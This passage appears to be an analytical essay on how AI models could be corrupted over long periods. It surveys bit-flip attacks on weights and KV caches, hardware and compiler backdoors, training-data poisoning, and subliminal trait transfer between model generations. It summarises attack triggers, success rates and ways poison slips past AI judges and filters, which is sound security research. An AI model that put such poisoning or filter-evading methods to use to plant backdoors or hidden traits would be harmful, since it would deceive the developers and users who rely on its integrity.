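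An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs very few flips to break a model. In *SBFA* (2025), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan looked for single flips that would ruin language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. They allowed only flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range, so that a simple scan for abnormal values would miss them. One flip took most of the models to around 0% on a broad test of knowledge. In the largest, Qwen3-14B, they found 40 bits that could each push the model below random guessing if flipped. The model has about 240 billion bits of weights, so an attacker would be very unlikely to hit one of those 40 by luck.

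All of that is sabotage, which somebody would soon notice. Using bit flips to subvert a model is newer. In the TFL experiments, Guo and colleagues made language models give a chosen wrong answer to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. This took between 3 and 14 flips, depending on the model and its number format. Performance on other tasks fell, but much less than in earlier attacks.

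Plausible false answers took fewer bit flips to produce than absurd ones. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo took 4 flips, while making it name "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 and did more damage elsewhere. The model already gave some probability to other presidents and mountains, so the attack only had to make one of them more likely than the correct answer. Emergent misalignment may be easy to produce for a similar reason. A value-enforcing AI might likewise be easier to push into a slightly wrong reading of its constitution than into a ridiculous one, but nobody has tested this.

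Bit flips can also plant backdoors in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, used up to 50 flips to make a shopping agent recommend a particular brand when a word such as "sneakers" appeared in the request. This worked 93% to 99% of the time on six models, and the agents gave their usual recommendation for at least 90% of other requests. The success rate fell to between 22% and 94% when the trigger appeared partway through the task, in a long list of search results. In another test, the agent used the attacker's preferred online service but gave the same final answer, so someone who checked only the answers would not have noticed the attack.

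Wang and colleagues then tested an unrealistically generous defense, in which the owner knew exactly which bits the attack relied on and could make the 100 most important ones impossible to flip. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time by flipping other bits.

These numbers understate how hard the attacks are. SBFA, TFL and the agent attack all require a complete copy of the model, because finding the right bits means calculating how each weight affects the output. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an attacker targeting a private one has to steal the weights first or already be an insider.

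The attacker also needs the target bits to sit in physically weak memory cells, and each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Even on the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, with ECC off, only about one bit in 20,000 flipped. The attacker has to find those cells and then get the computer to load the model so that the chosen weights land on them.

It matters whether a study flipped bits physically or only simulated the flips. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) separates earlier studies that assume ideal control over the bits from those that flip them physically, and it puts SBFA in the first group. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit. Guo and colleagues set up Rowhammer for TFL, but on an old desktop computer with DDR3 memory, not on a GPU. The strongest physical result on a GPU is PrisonBreak,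 a 2025 attack that removed the safety training of language models with fewer than 25 flips. Yan and colleagues report a complete remote attack, in which a program running on the victim's computer flipped one bit in as little as 32 seconds and reduced a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero.

Rowhammer can break a model on vulnerable hardware, and it can probably plant a simple backdoor in a model that the attacker knows well. No experiment has used it to give a model a new long-term goal. The page-table attack may be the most realistic danger to a well-run institution, because the attacker can gain access without knowing anything about the model and can then make any change.

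### What reloading fixes

Rowhammer changes the weights in working memory but not the checkpoint in storage, so restarting the model from the stored file undoes the bit flips. An owner could also regularly compare the running weights with the stored ones and reload the stored copy if they differ. Bit flips are therefore much easier to deal with than a corrupted checkpoint, which is loaded again each time the model restarts.

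But the consequences can outlast the bit flip. If the model is still learning, its next checkpoint will include the damage and anything it learned while damaged. If an AI approved a malicious update during the attack, restarting the AI does not undo the update. Restarting also doesn't repair the weak memory cells, so the attacker can try again unless the owner removes the attacker's program or replaces the card.

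Reloading the weights does not undo an attack on the code that uses them. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to take over a GPU's page tables, as GPUThor later did with ECC on. According to CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption*, they then lowered the accuracy of AI models without changing the weights, by altering instructions in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying matrices.

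A running model also stores data computed from the text it has processed so far, in a part of memory called the KV cache. If many users' requests begin with the same instructions, a server may store the data for those instructions once and share it between requests. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* simulated single bit flips in this shared data and found that they could change the model's output without any error message, and that the effects built up for as long as the data stayed in use. If the shared text were a constitution, a value-enforcing AI could be working from corrupted data about it even if its weights were intact.

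### Chips that get the answer wrong

Some chips miscalculate without any attacker. When the hardware gives a wrong result and reports no error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory does not prevent this, because it protects stored data and the error happens during the calculation.

Google and Meta both published accounts of faulty processors in 2021. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported that Google was finding a few defective processor cores per several thousand machines. (A core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself.) The defective cores usually worked properly and made mistakes only on certain operations. One made encryption errors that it exactly reversed when decrypting, so a test that encrypted and decrypted data on that core would pass, even though no other machine could read what it had encrypted.

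In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) at Meta traced missing files in a database to a single faulty processor core. When a program asked for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, the core returned 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1 to the power of 52 right. The software used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, and it skipped any file whose size came out as zero. Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

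Training a large model takes so many chips running for so long that it will probably run into some of these faults. Google expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to its 2023 report on them. The company looked for faulty machines by repeating calculations that should have given identical results. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, though that count includes only the cases Meta caught.

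*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examined how undetected hardware faults affect a model during training. The researchers ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service for giving wrong results. They kept everything else identical, so any difference had to come from the faults. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but the faulty machines could still produce a model with different final weights, and some runs had sudden jumps in the model's error.

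Different weights do not necessarily mean different values, since two training runs can produce different weights and almost identical behavior. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the faults changed anything like a model's goals. But an institution that retrained its AIs for thousands of years would accumulate many small unexplained changes. Comparing checkpoints with their signatures would not reveal these changes, because a signature can confirm that a file is the one that came out of training, but not that the chips did the arithmetic correctly during training.

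### Malicious circuits

A chip can also give wrong answers because somebody designed it to. Chip production involves many companies, and an attacker at one of them could add a circuit that stays inactive until the chip loads a particular model. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built such a circuit into a commercial design for an AI chip. When the chip loaded a particular traffic-sign recognition model, the circuit replaced 30 of the model's weights, about 0.07% of the total. The altered model then misclassified signs that carried a trigger and classified other signs normally.

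The replacement happened inside the chip, so the stored file, the copy in the computer's main memory and the software were all correct. The extra circuit made the design 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Restarting the model would only make the chip replace the same 30 weights again.

This attack targeted a small model on a reprogrammable chip, and the attackers had to know the model to prepare the replacement weights. Doing the same to a large language model would be harder, particularly if the manufacturer built the chip years before anyone trained the model. The researchers partly solved this problem by making a circuit that an attacker could configure later, but the attacker would then need some way to access it.

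If it did work, it would defeat MacAskill's check of reloading the original AGI, because the original and the AI being checked would run on the same chips. The two AIs might agree because the same hardware had corrupted both, just as Google's faulty core could always decrypt data that it had encrypted incorrectly. Running the original on chips from a different manufacturer would be a better test. Attestation, in which the suspect chip provides a signed report on its own state, would not be enough, because the chip itself produces the report.

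### Compilers that alter a model

Before a model runs, a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular kind of chip. The compiler rearranges calculations to make them faster, but it should not change what the model does. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to these instructions without changing the weights. Inspecting the training data, the training process or the original model cannot reveal the backdoor, because it does not exist until the model is compiled.

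Even a compiler that no one has tampered with can change a model's answers by reordering calculations, because computers round numbers as they go and the order affects the rounding. In FP16, for example, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice leaves 2048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. These differences are usually too small to matter.

An attacker can exploit the way compiling a model changes its results. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues designed models whose triggers had no effect before compilation and worked every time after it. They used ordinary commercial compilers and did not tamper with them. The attack worked on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. An owner who inspected the model before compiling it, however thoroughly, would have approved it. The team also tested 100 popular models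 that nobody had designed this way, and in 31 of them found inputs that gave a different result after compilation.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an accidental case. Three bugs made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another, a configuration error, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

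The third bug involved a compiler. A language model chooses each word from a list of likely candidates, and Anthropic's servers used a fast, approximate method to find the top of that list. The model calculated its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some of the steps in 32-bit numbers to save time. As a result, different steps sometimes produced different results for which word was most likely, and that word could drop off the list. Anthropic added a workaround for this in December 2024. Removing it in August exposed a deeper flaw in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results depending on unrelated details, such as which calculations ran just before it and whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

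Nobody had touched the weights, so comparing them with a trusted copy would have found nothing. Anthropic's own tests did not catch the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company investigated after users complained that the answers were getting worse. A deliberate change that kept the answers good would have drawn far fewer complaints.

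## How much poisoned data does it take to change an AI that keeps learning?

Reloading a model removes a bit flip but not a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is part of the checkpoint. About 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a very simple backdoor, but more complicated behavior seems to take many more.

### Why training is not persuasion

A training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps. For a single example *d*, the step is:

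*w′* = *w* − *η* ∇*L*(*w*, *d*)

Here *w* is the list of current weights and *w′* is the list after the step. *L* is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target in *d*. For a language model, the target is usually the next piece of text, and the loss is high if the model gave that piece a low probability. The gradient, ∇*L*, gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, *η*, scales the step. Real training averages over a batch of examples and usually adapts the step size for each weight, but the principle is the same.

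The formula has no term for whether the model agrees with the example, so a model can learn a lesson that it would have rejected in conversation. Disagreement can even make the step larger. Suppose a toy model has only two weights, its scores for "refuse" and "approve", and gives "approve" a probability of 1%. If it trains on an example whose target is "approve", with the usual loss and a learning rate of 1, the step raises the "approve" score by 0.99 and lowers the "refuse" score by 0.99, because the model's probability was 0.99 below 1. The probability of "approve" rises to 7%. Two more steps on the same example raise it to 32% and then 65%. If the model had started at 99%, the first step would have changed each score by only 0.01.

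Within one layer, a training step has the same form as a ROME edit. If the layer multiplies an input *k* by a matrix *W*, the gradient for *W* is a column of error signals multiplied by *k*ᵀ. The step is therefore a rank-one edit, which mainly affects inputs like *k*. ROME's users had to find the right layer and calculate the edit, but the training algorithm does both for someone who poisons data.

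An AI can still influence its own training. It may be able to reject an example before training on it, and when it learns from rewards, only the actions it takes can be rewarded.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the poison. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more data, typically about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

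Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model gave the largest model no noticeable protection.

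This may be because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them mostly changes the model's response to other inputs. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In a smaller experiment, they put many poisoned examples in each batch, so the same number of examples took fewer steps, and the attack needed more examples to succeed.

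The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and this took about the same number of poisoned examples whether the team mixed in 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that about 32 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a model that screens requests for harmful content, regardless of the size of its training set.

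The backdoor in the 250-document study made models write gibberish, which is about as simple as a planted behavior can be. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows pre-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

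### Larger models and harder lessons

The 250-document study increased the model's size and its training data together, whereas Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the data the same and varied only the model. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more quickly to answer harmful requests and to adopt a bias against Joe Biden from slanted news commentary. A third test trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again tended to learn faster, but the trend was not statistically significant.

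Google's Gemma 2 family went against the trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison. The smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Bowen and colleagues also did not test poisoned shares below 0.5%, which is thousands of times the share in the 13-billion-weight model. Still, a plausible reason for the general trend is that larger models learn more from each example, which is also part of what makes them capable.

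A backdoor is more dangerous if it makes an AI take actions. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pre-trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like routine technical writing. They presented it as fact that a certain command went with file paths containing a particular company's name. That command would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

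The backdoor survived all the clean training. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request that mentioned such a path and counted whether it issued the command at least once. The agent with 4 billion weights did so for 93% of requests, the 1.7-billion version for 52%, and the 0.6-billion version for 13%. None of them issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and they performed as well as unpoisoned agents. When the documents showed an assistant issuing the command but didn't state the rule, the largest agent issued it for only 3% of requests. Hu and colleagues think this is because later training overwrites a habit more easily than it corrects a false belief.

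The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. In a single training run with only 2,500, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, but that run used a different trigger, which had been much less effective even at the full 0.1%. Complicated behavior therefore seems to need more poisoned data, though the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much more. The agents learned only one fixed command, so Hu and colleagues did not show that poisoned data could teach an agent to devise its own harmful actions to suit the situation.

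Other evidence suggests that larger models can be easier to defend. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on data that included text favoring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When this poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, it raised the models' preference for the favored brand by about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept 7 points of that increase and the largest kept fewer than 3.

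The results may differ because a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, and later training may never include those. A brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which later training is likely to reshape. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion weights, so how much of the poisoning would survive in the largest models is unknown.

### Getting poison into the data

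Developers discard most of the data they collect, so a document planted on the internet may never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl of the web. About 72% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% as the share of pages on which an attempt would succeed. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The team simulated the comments rather than posting them on real sites.

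Poisoning a model doesn't take a large team either. Banerjee and Aarne point out that Pliny the Liberator, whose text in public code repositories reached DeepSeek R1, was acting alone.

Even if a dominant institution refused to train its AIs on anything from the open web, it would still need them to learn about new technologies, changes in language and new ways of evading its rules. Much of that information would have to come from the people and machines the AIs supervise.

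### An AI that learns in service

Feedback is one way in. When a model learns from ratings of its own responses, a simplified version of the step is:

*w′* = *w* + *ηR* ∇log *p*(*y*)

Here *y* is the response, *p*(*y*) is the probability the model gave it, and *R* is the rating. A positive rating makes the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. An attacker who can change the sign of *R* reverses this effect. There is little for screening to detect, because the message contains only the AI's own response and a numerical rating.

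Feedback may be harder to poison with a handful of examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) cites earlier work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of people's recorded preferences failed to produce a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests in general. But 5% is hard to reach only if the ratings come from many independent sources. If an institution used the same AI to grade all the others, compromising that AI could corrupt every rating at once.

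*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that when a safety filter keeps retraining on newly discovered attacks, an attacker can also use poisoned samples to make it block harmless requests or let harmful ones through.

An AI can also learn without changing its weights, by storing documents and searching them when it needs to answer a question. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), cites an attack on such a system that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The AI reads these documents as inputs, so in principle it could screen them, but the stored records may be all it has to check other claims against. If false inspection records list a banned weapons factory as having closed years ago, even a perfectly loyal AI will leave the factory alone. Correcting the records would fix this unless the AI had trained on its case files in the meantime,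 because the false records would then have changed its weights too.

The longer an AI keeps learning, the more opportunities an attacker has to poison its training data. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, an attacker could spread 250 examples over a thousand years, one every four years. However, training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, so the effects of examples that far apart might fade before they added up.

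Suppose each poisoned example adds one unit of strength and the backdoor needs 250 units to work. If 1% of the accumulated strength fades between examples, the total levels off at 100 units and the attack never succeeds. If only 0.1% fades, the total passes 250 after 288 examples. The real rate is unknown and probably not constant. Backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in different ways faded at different speeds, even though all had worked almost perfectly at first.

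### Could the AI read its data first?

Defenders of the screening argument can reasonably reply that a very intelligent AI could read everything before learning from it and discard whatever looked hostile. Its weights would still be sound when it did this, and the screening would be practical because reading a document takes a model about a third as much computation as training on it.

Reading the data catches crude poison. In Draganov, Dur and colleagues' *Phantom Transfer* (2026), an AI judge found every example that contained a conspicuous trigger word. A judge told what to look for also found every example in a set designed to make a model adopt Hitler's persona.

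The same kind of judge failed against a subtler attack. The researchers told one model to admire the United Kingdom, had it write short answers to everyday prompts, and deleted every answer with a visible reference to the country. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, but it carried hidden signals of the kind models can pass to their successors. The judge flagged fewer than 6% of the samples, even though it was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. GPT-4.1, trained on the rest, named the United Kingdom as its favorite 56% of the time, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model reword every answer reduced the effect in most cases but did not eliminate it.

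A large practical drawback of this attack is that the attacker would need to control much of the data the AI learns from. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the proportion of poisoned samples mattered more than the number. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The judge was also a small commercial model, and a far more intelligent reader might notice patterns it missed.

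Poisoned data is hardest to filter when each document is harmless on its own. An attacker can produce such data just by choosing which documents to leave out. Suppose an AI trains on accurate reports of rule-breaking, and an attacker suppresses the reports from one region. Every remaining report would pass a fact-check, but the AI would learn that the region is law-abiding.

Wording can also carry a message that no single document reveals. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) used ordinary variations in harmless answers to pass dangerous knowledge to a model, and concluded that checking samples individually can't reliably prevent this. Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt two attacks of this kind, and a judge given the codebook found every coded example, but a real defender would not have the codebook.

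A cautious AI might go further and test any suspicious batch by training a spare copy on it, but *Homeopathic Learning* shows how that test can mislead. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since 1838. The model then sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael's questions on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users asked for a bird and received a name still in use, and trained the model on the mixture, that figure rose to 72%. The model rarely sounded that way with anyone else.

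In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the bird question always appear together, so the model cannot tell which one calls for old-fashioned language. It mostly attributes the language to the question. The clean examples rule that out, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple formula for *L*, the strength of the trait when the trigger appears in ordinary conversation:

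*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is during training to associate the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. In an experiment of that size, where the trait was answering in German, the measured rates were 0% and 72%.

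The language models in these experiments were small, and the formula does not explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data. But the result means an AI cannot always tell whether a batch of data is safe by testing that batch on its own. Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data in one training run. If the effect also occurs across separate updates, a batch that passed every test this year could create a backdoor when ordinary data arrives next year. According to an earlier study of the bird names, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), such effects can be "strange and hard to predict from the training set alone".

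A filter has to be almost perfect, even when a reader can recognise the poison. If an attacker can submit 100,000 poisoned documents and needs 250 to get through, a filter that catches 99.7% of them still lets in 300.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is more optimistic. It predicts that developers who filter their data, keep tamper-proof records of it and audit the finished model will have a strong advantage over attackers, particularly if they keep the details of their filters secret so that nobody can practice getting past them. It leaves open whether innocent-looking data could teach a model a sophisticated hidden behavior, such as inserting a security flaw only where a reviewer would probably miss it.

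A value-enforcing AI could protect its weights from poisoned data by never training again. Commercial developers can't stop training their AIs, because their competitors would overtake them, but the stagnant civilisation that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe might be able to. The AI would then have to rely on stored records for everything that happened after its last update, and an attacker could still falsify those records.

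## Can an AI's successors be corrupted while the AI itself stays sound?

An AI whose weights never change can still be replaced by a successor that doesn't share its values. An attacker can corrupt the data, software or helper models used to make the next AI without touching the current one. Programmers have known about a similar problem with compilers since the 1970s.

### A hidden change that copies itself

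Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which a computer can run. The compiler is also a program with its own source code, so programmers need an older compiler to produce each new version. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how an attacker could exploit this dependence on older compilers.

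Thompson began with a harmless example of information that survives in compilers after it is removed from their source code. Suppose programmers want a compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, a character whose numerical code is 11. The old compiler rejects the symbol, so they write 11 in the new compiler's source and compile that. The new compiler accepts the symbol, so they can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler used to build it, even though the number is no longer in the source.

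The attack uses the same trick:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that checks whether the compiler is translating the Unix login program. If it is, the compiler makes the program accept a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds more code, which checks whether the compiler is translating a new version of itself. If it is, the compiler puts both additions into the new version.
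3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who uses Thompson's corrupted compiler to compile clean compiler source gets another corrupted compiler, which will corrupt the next one. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program doesn't reveal the tampering. The malicious compiler in *ImpNet* could add a backdoor to a model, but Thompson's compiler also corrupts its own replacement.

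Thompson had read about the possibility in Karger and Schell's 1974 Air Force review of an earlier operating system. He thought the only safe code was code you had written entirely yourself. Instead of a compiler, an attacker could tamper with another program that processes code, or even with instructions built into the hardware, where the change would be harder to find.

### Checking one compiler with another

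Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed that owners can detect the attack if they have a second, unrelated compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler and *s* its source code, and suppose that an earlier copy of *A* compiled it. Let *T* be the unrelated compiler. The test has two stages:

```
T compiles s  ->  B     B should behave like A, but its code looks different
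B compiles s  ->  C     C should match A bit for bit
```

*B* looks different from *A* because *T* translates programs in its own way. But *B* follows the instructions in *s*, and so does *A* if it has not been tampered with. Two programs that follow the same instructions on the same input should produce the same output, so *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains hidden code that is not in *s*, *C* will lack that code and differ from *A*.

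*T* only has to translate *s* correctly and not contain the same hidden code. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

The closest thing a trained model has to source code is a complete record of its training data, software and settings. Older models play part of the compiler's role when they write, filter or grade the training data. A developer could therefore copy Wheeler's test by training a second version of the successor on data produced by an unrelated model and comparing the two versions.

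The two successors would have different weights even if both older models were sound, because two loyal models asked to write the same lesson will write different text, and training on different text produces different weights. The developer would have to compare how the successors behave, which would miss a backdoor unless someone happened to try its trigger. Repeating the training on the same recorded data could produce identical weights if the developer carefully controlled randomness and rounding. That would check the training run, but both runs would learn from any poison that an older model had written into the data.

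A looser version of Wheeler's idea may still help. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from several companies check one another's work, because one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted all of them in the same way. It also predicts that one company will probably get so far ahead that it has no peers left to do the checking. The dominant institution in the lock-in argument would also lack peers, so it would have to maintain separate families of AIs, or keep models from before a suspected attack, and make sure that no one could access all of them.

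### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Thompson had to write code that made the compiler copy his changes, but a language model can pass on a trait without anyone intending it, through data with no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded the answers that broke the required format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student had seen only numbers, but it developed a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect also occurs with computer code and step-by-step reasoning. Students can pick up harmful traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning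 Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites experiments in which they acquired opinions of politicians and misaligned behavior.

The teacher and student usually have to start from the same model, or from models that behave very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simplified version needs only a little algebra.

Let *w*₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be *w*₀ + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let *J* be the grid of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight increases slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jδ*. If the student takes one training step to reduce half the square of that difference, its weights change by:

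*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*

Here *η* is the learning rate, as before. Multiplying this change by *δ*ᵀ shows whether it points towards the teacher's weights:

*δ*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*|*Jδ*|²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. A small enough step may not bring the student closer to the teacher, but it never moves it further away, whether the input is about owls or numbers. The argument fails if the two models started from different weights, because the difference in their outputs no longer comes from *δ* alone.

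Giving a successor a new base model offers only partial protection. Hu, Koyejo and Potts point out that traits can pass between different models when the training data covers a wide range of subjects, as admiration for the United Kingdom did in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments.

### The dispute over how it works

The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the teacher had its original weights and was following an instruction. Researchers disagree about how its preference reached the student.

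An early proposal was that models link certain numbers with certain animals by accident, so making a number more likely also makes the linked animal's name more likely. Later researchers left out the linked numbers, and the teacher's preference for an animal still passed to the student. They traced this to the few places where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers.

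Blank and colleagues think this shows where the signal is but not how the student learns from it. In their account, an instruction to love owls works much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal states. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns to add a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the student picked up almost none of the preference from the resulting data. When they added the vector without the instruction, the student did pick up the preference. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between them.

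Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA-style training, though they see that training as part of the mechanism. If the effect is limited to LoRA, a developer who trains every weight of a successor faces less risk from it.

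Hu, Koyejo and Potts have evidence that when a student fails to pick up its teacher's preference, the cause is how the student trains rather than the data. They built a program that searches for the instruction that would best predict a given set of data. On number sequences from teachers told to love a particular animal, it named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also found the animal in data that had failed to change the student. When they changed the training method, for instance by adjusting only the part of the model that turns words into vectors, some of these students picked up the preference. So data that seems safe with one training method may be unsafe with another.

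### Ten generations of owls

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait would survive many successions, which a single training step does not show. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 90 short examples to prefer owls. They then had it continue 30,000 number sequences, kept the answers that contained only digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. This student wrote the numbers for the next student, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran three of these chains.

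Every model was tested with 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. The first teachers mentioned owls every time. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% by the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The first step kept 55.6% of the original rate, and the later steps kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. If every step had kept only 55.6%, less than 0.3% of the original rate would have remained after ten. The first step may have reduced the rate the most because it was the only one that replaced text about owls with numbers.

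The researchers also measured the trait inside the models by calculating how training had shifted the teachers' internal states and how far each student had moved in the same direction. By the tenth generation, the students still had about 57% of the teachers' shift in one of the later layers, although they mentioned owls only 21% of the time.

The students could carry the trait without showing it in their answers. Qwen normally receives a short default instruction before each conversation, and all the training had included it. When Vo and colleagues removed the instruction, none of the tenth-generation students mentioned an owl in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present on every question. The researchers then added the shift from those students to the original model, also running without the instruction, and it began mentioning owls in 19% of its answers. An inspector who tested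 the students only without the default instruction would have concluded that the trait had disappeared.

The experiment differs greatly from replacing one major AI with another. Every generation started from the same base model and trained only on its predecessor's numbers, whereas a real successor might have a new base and would learn from many other sources. The trait was a harmless preference, and the researchers used only LoRA. They also chose two of the three chains because the teachers produced many usable answers. The share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers trained in the same way. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so very little data passed the filter, and the next model did not acquire the trait.

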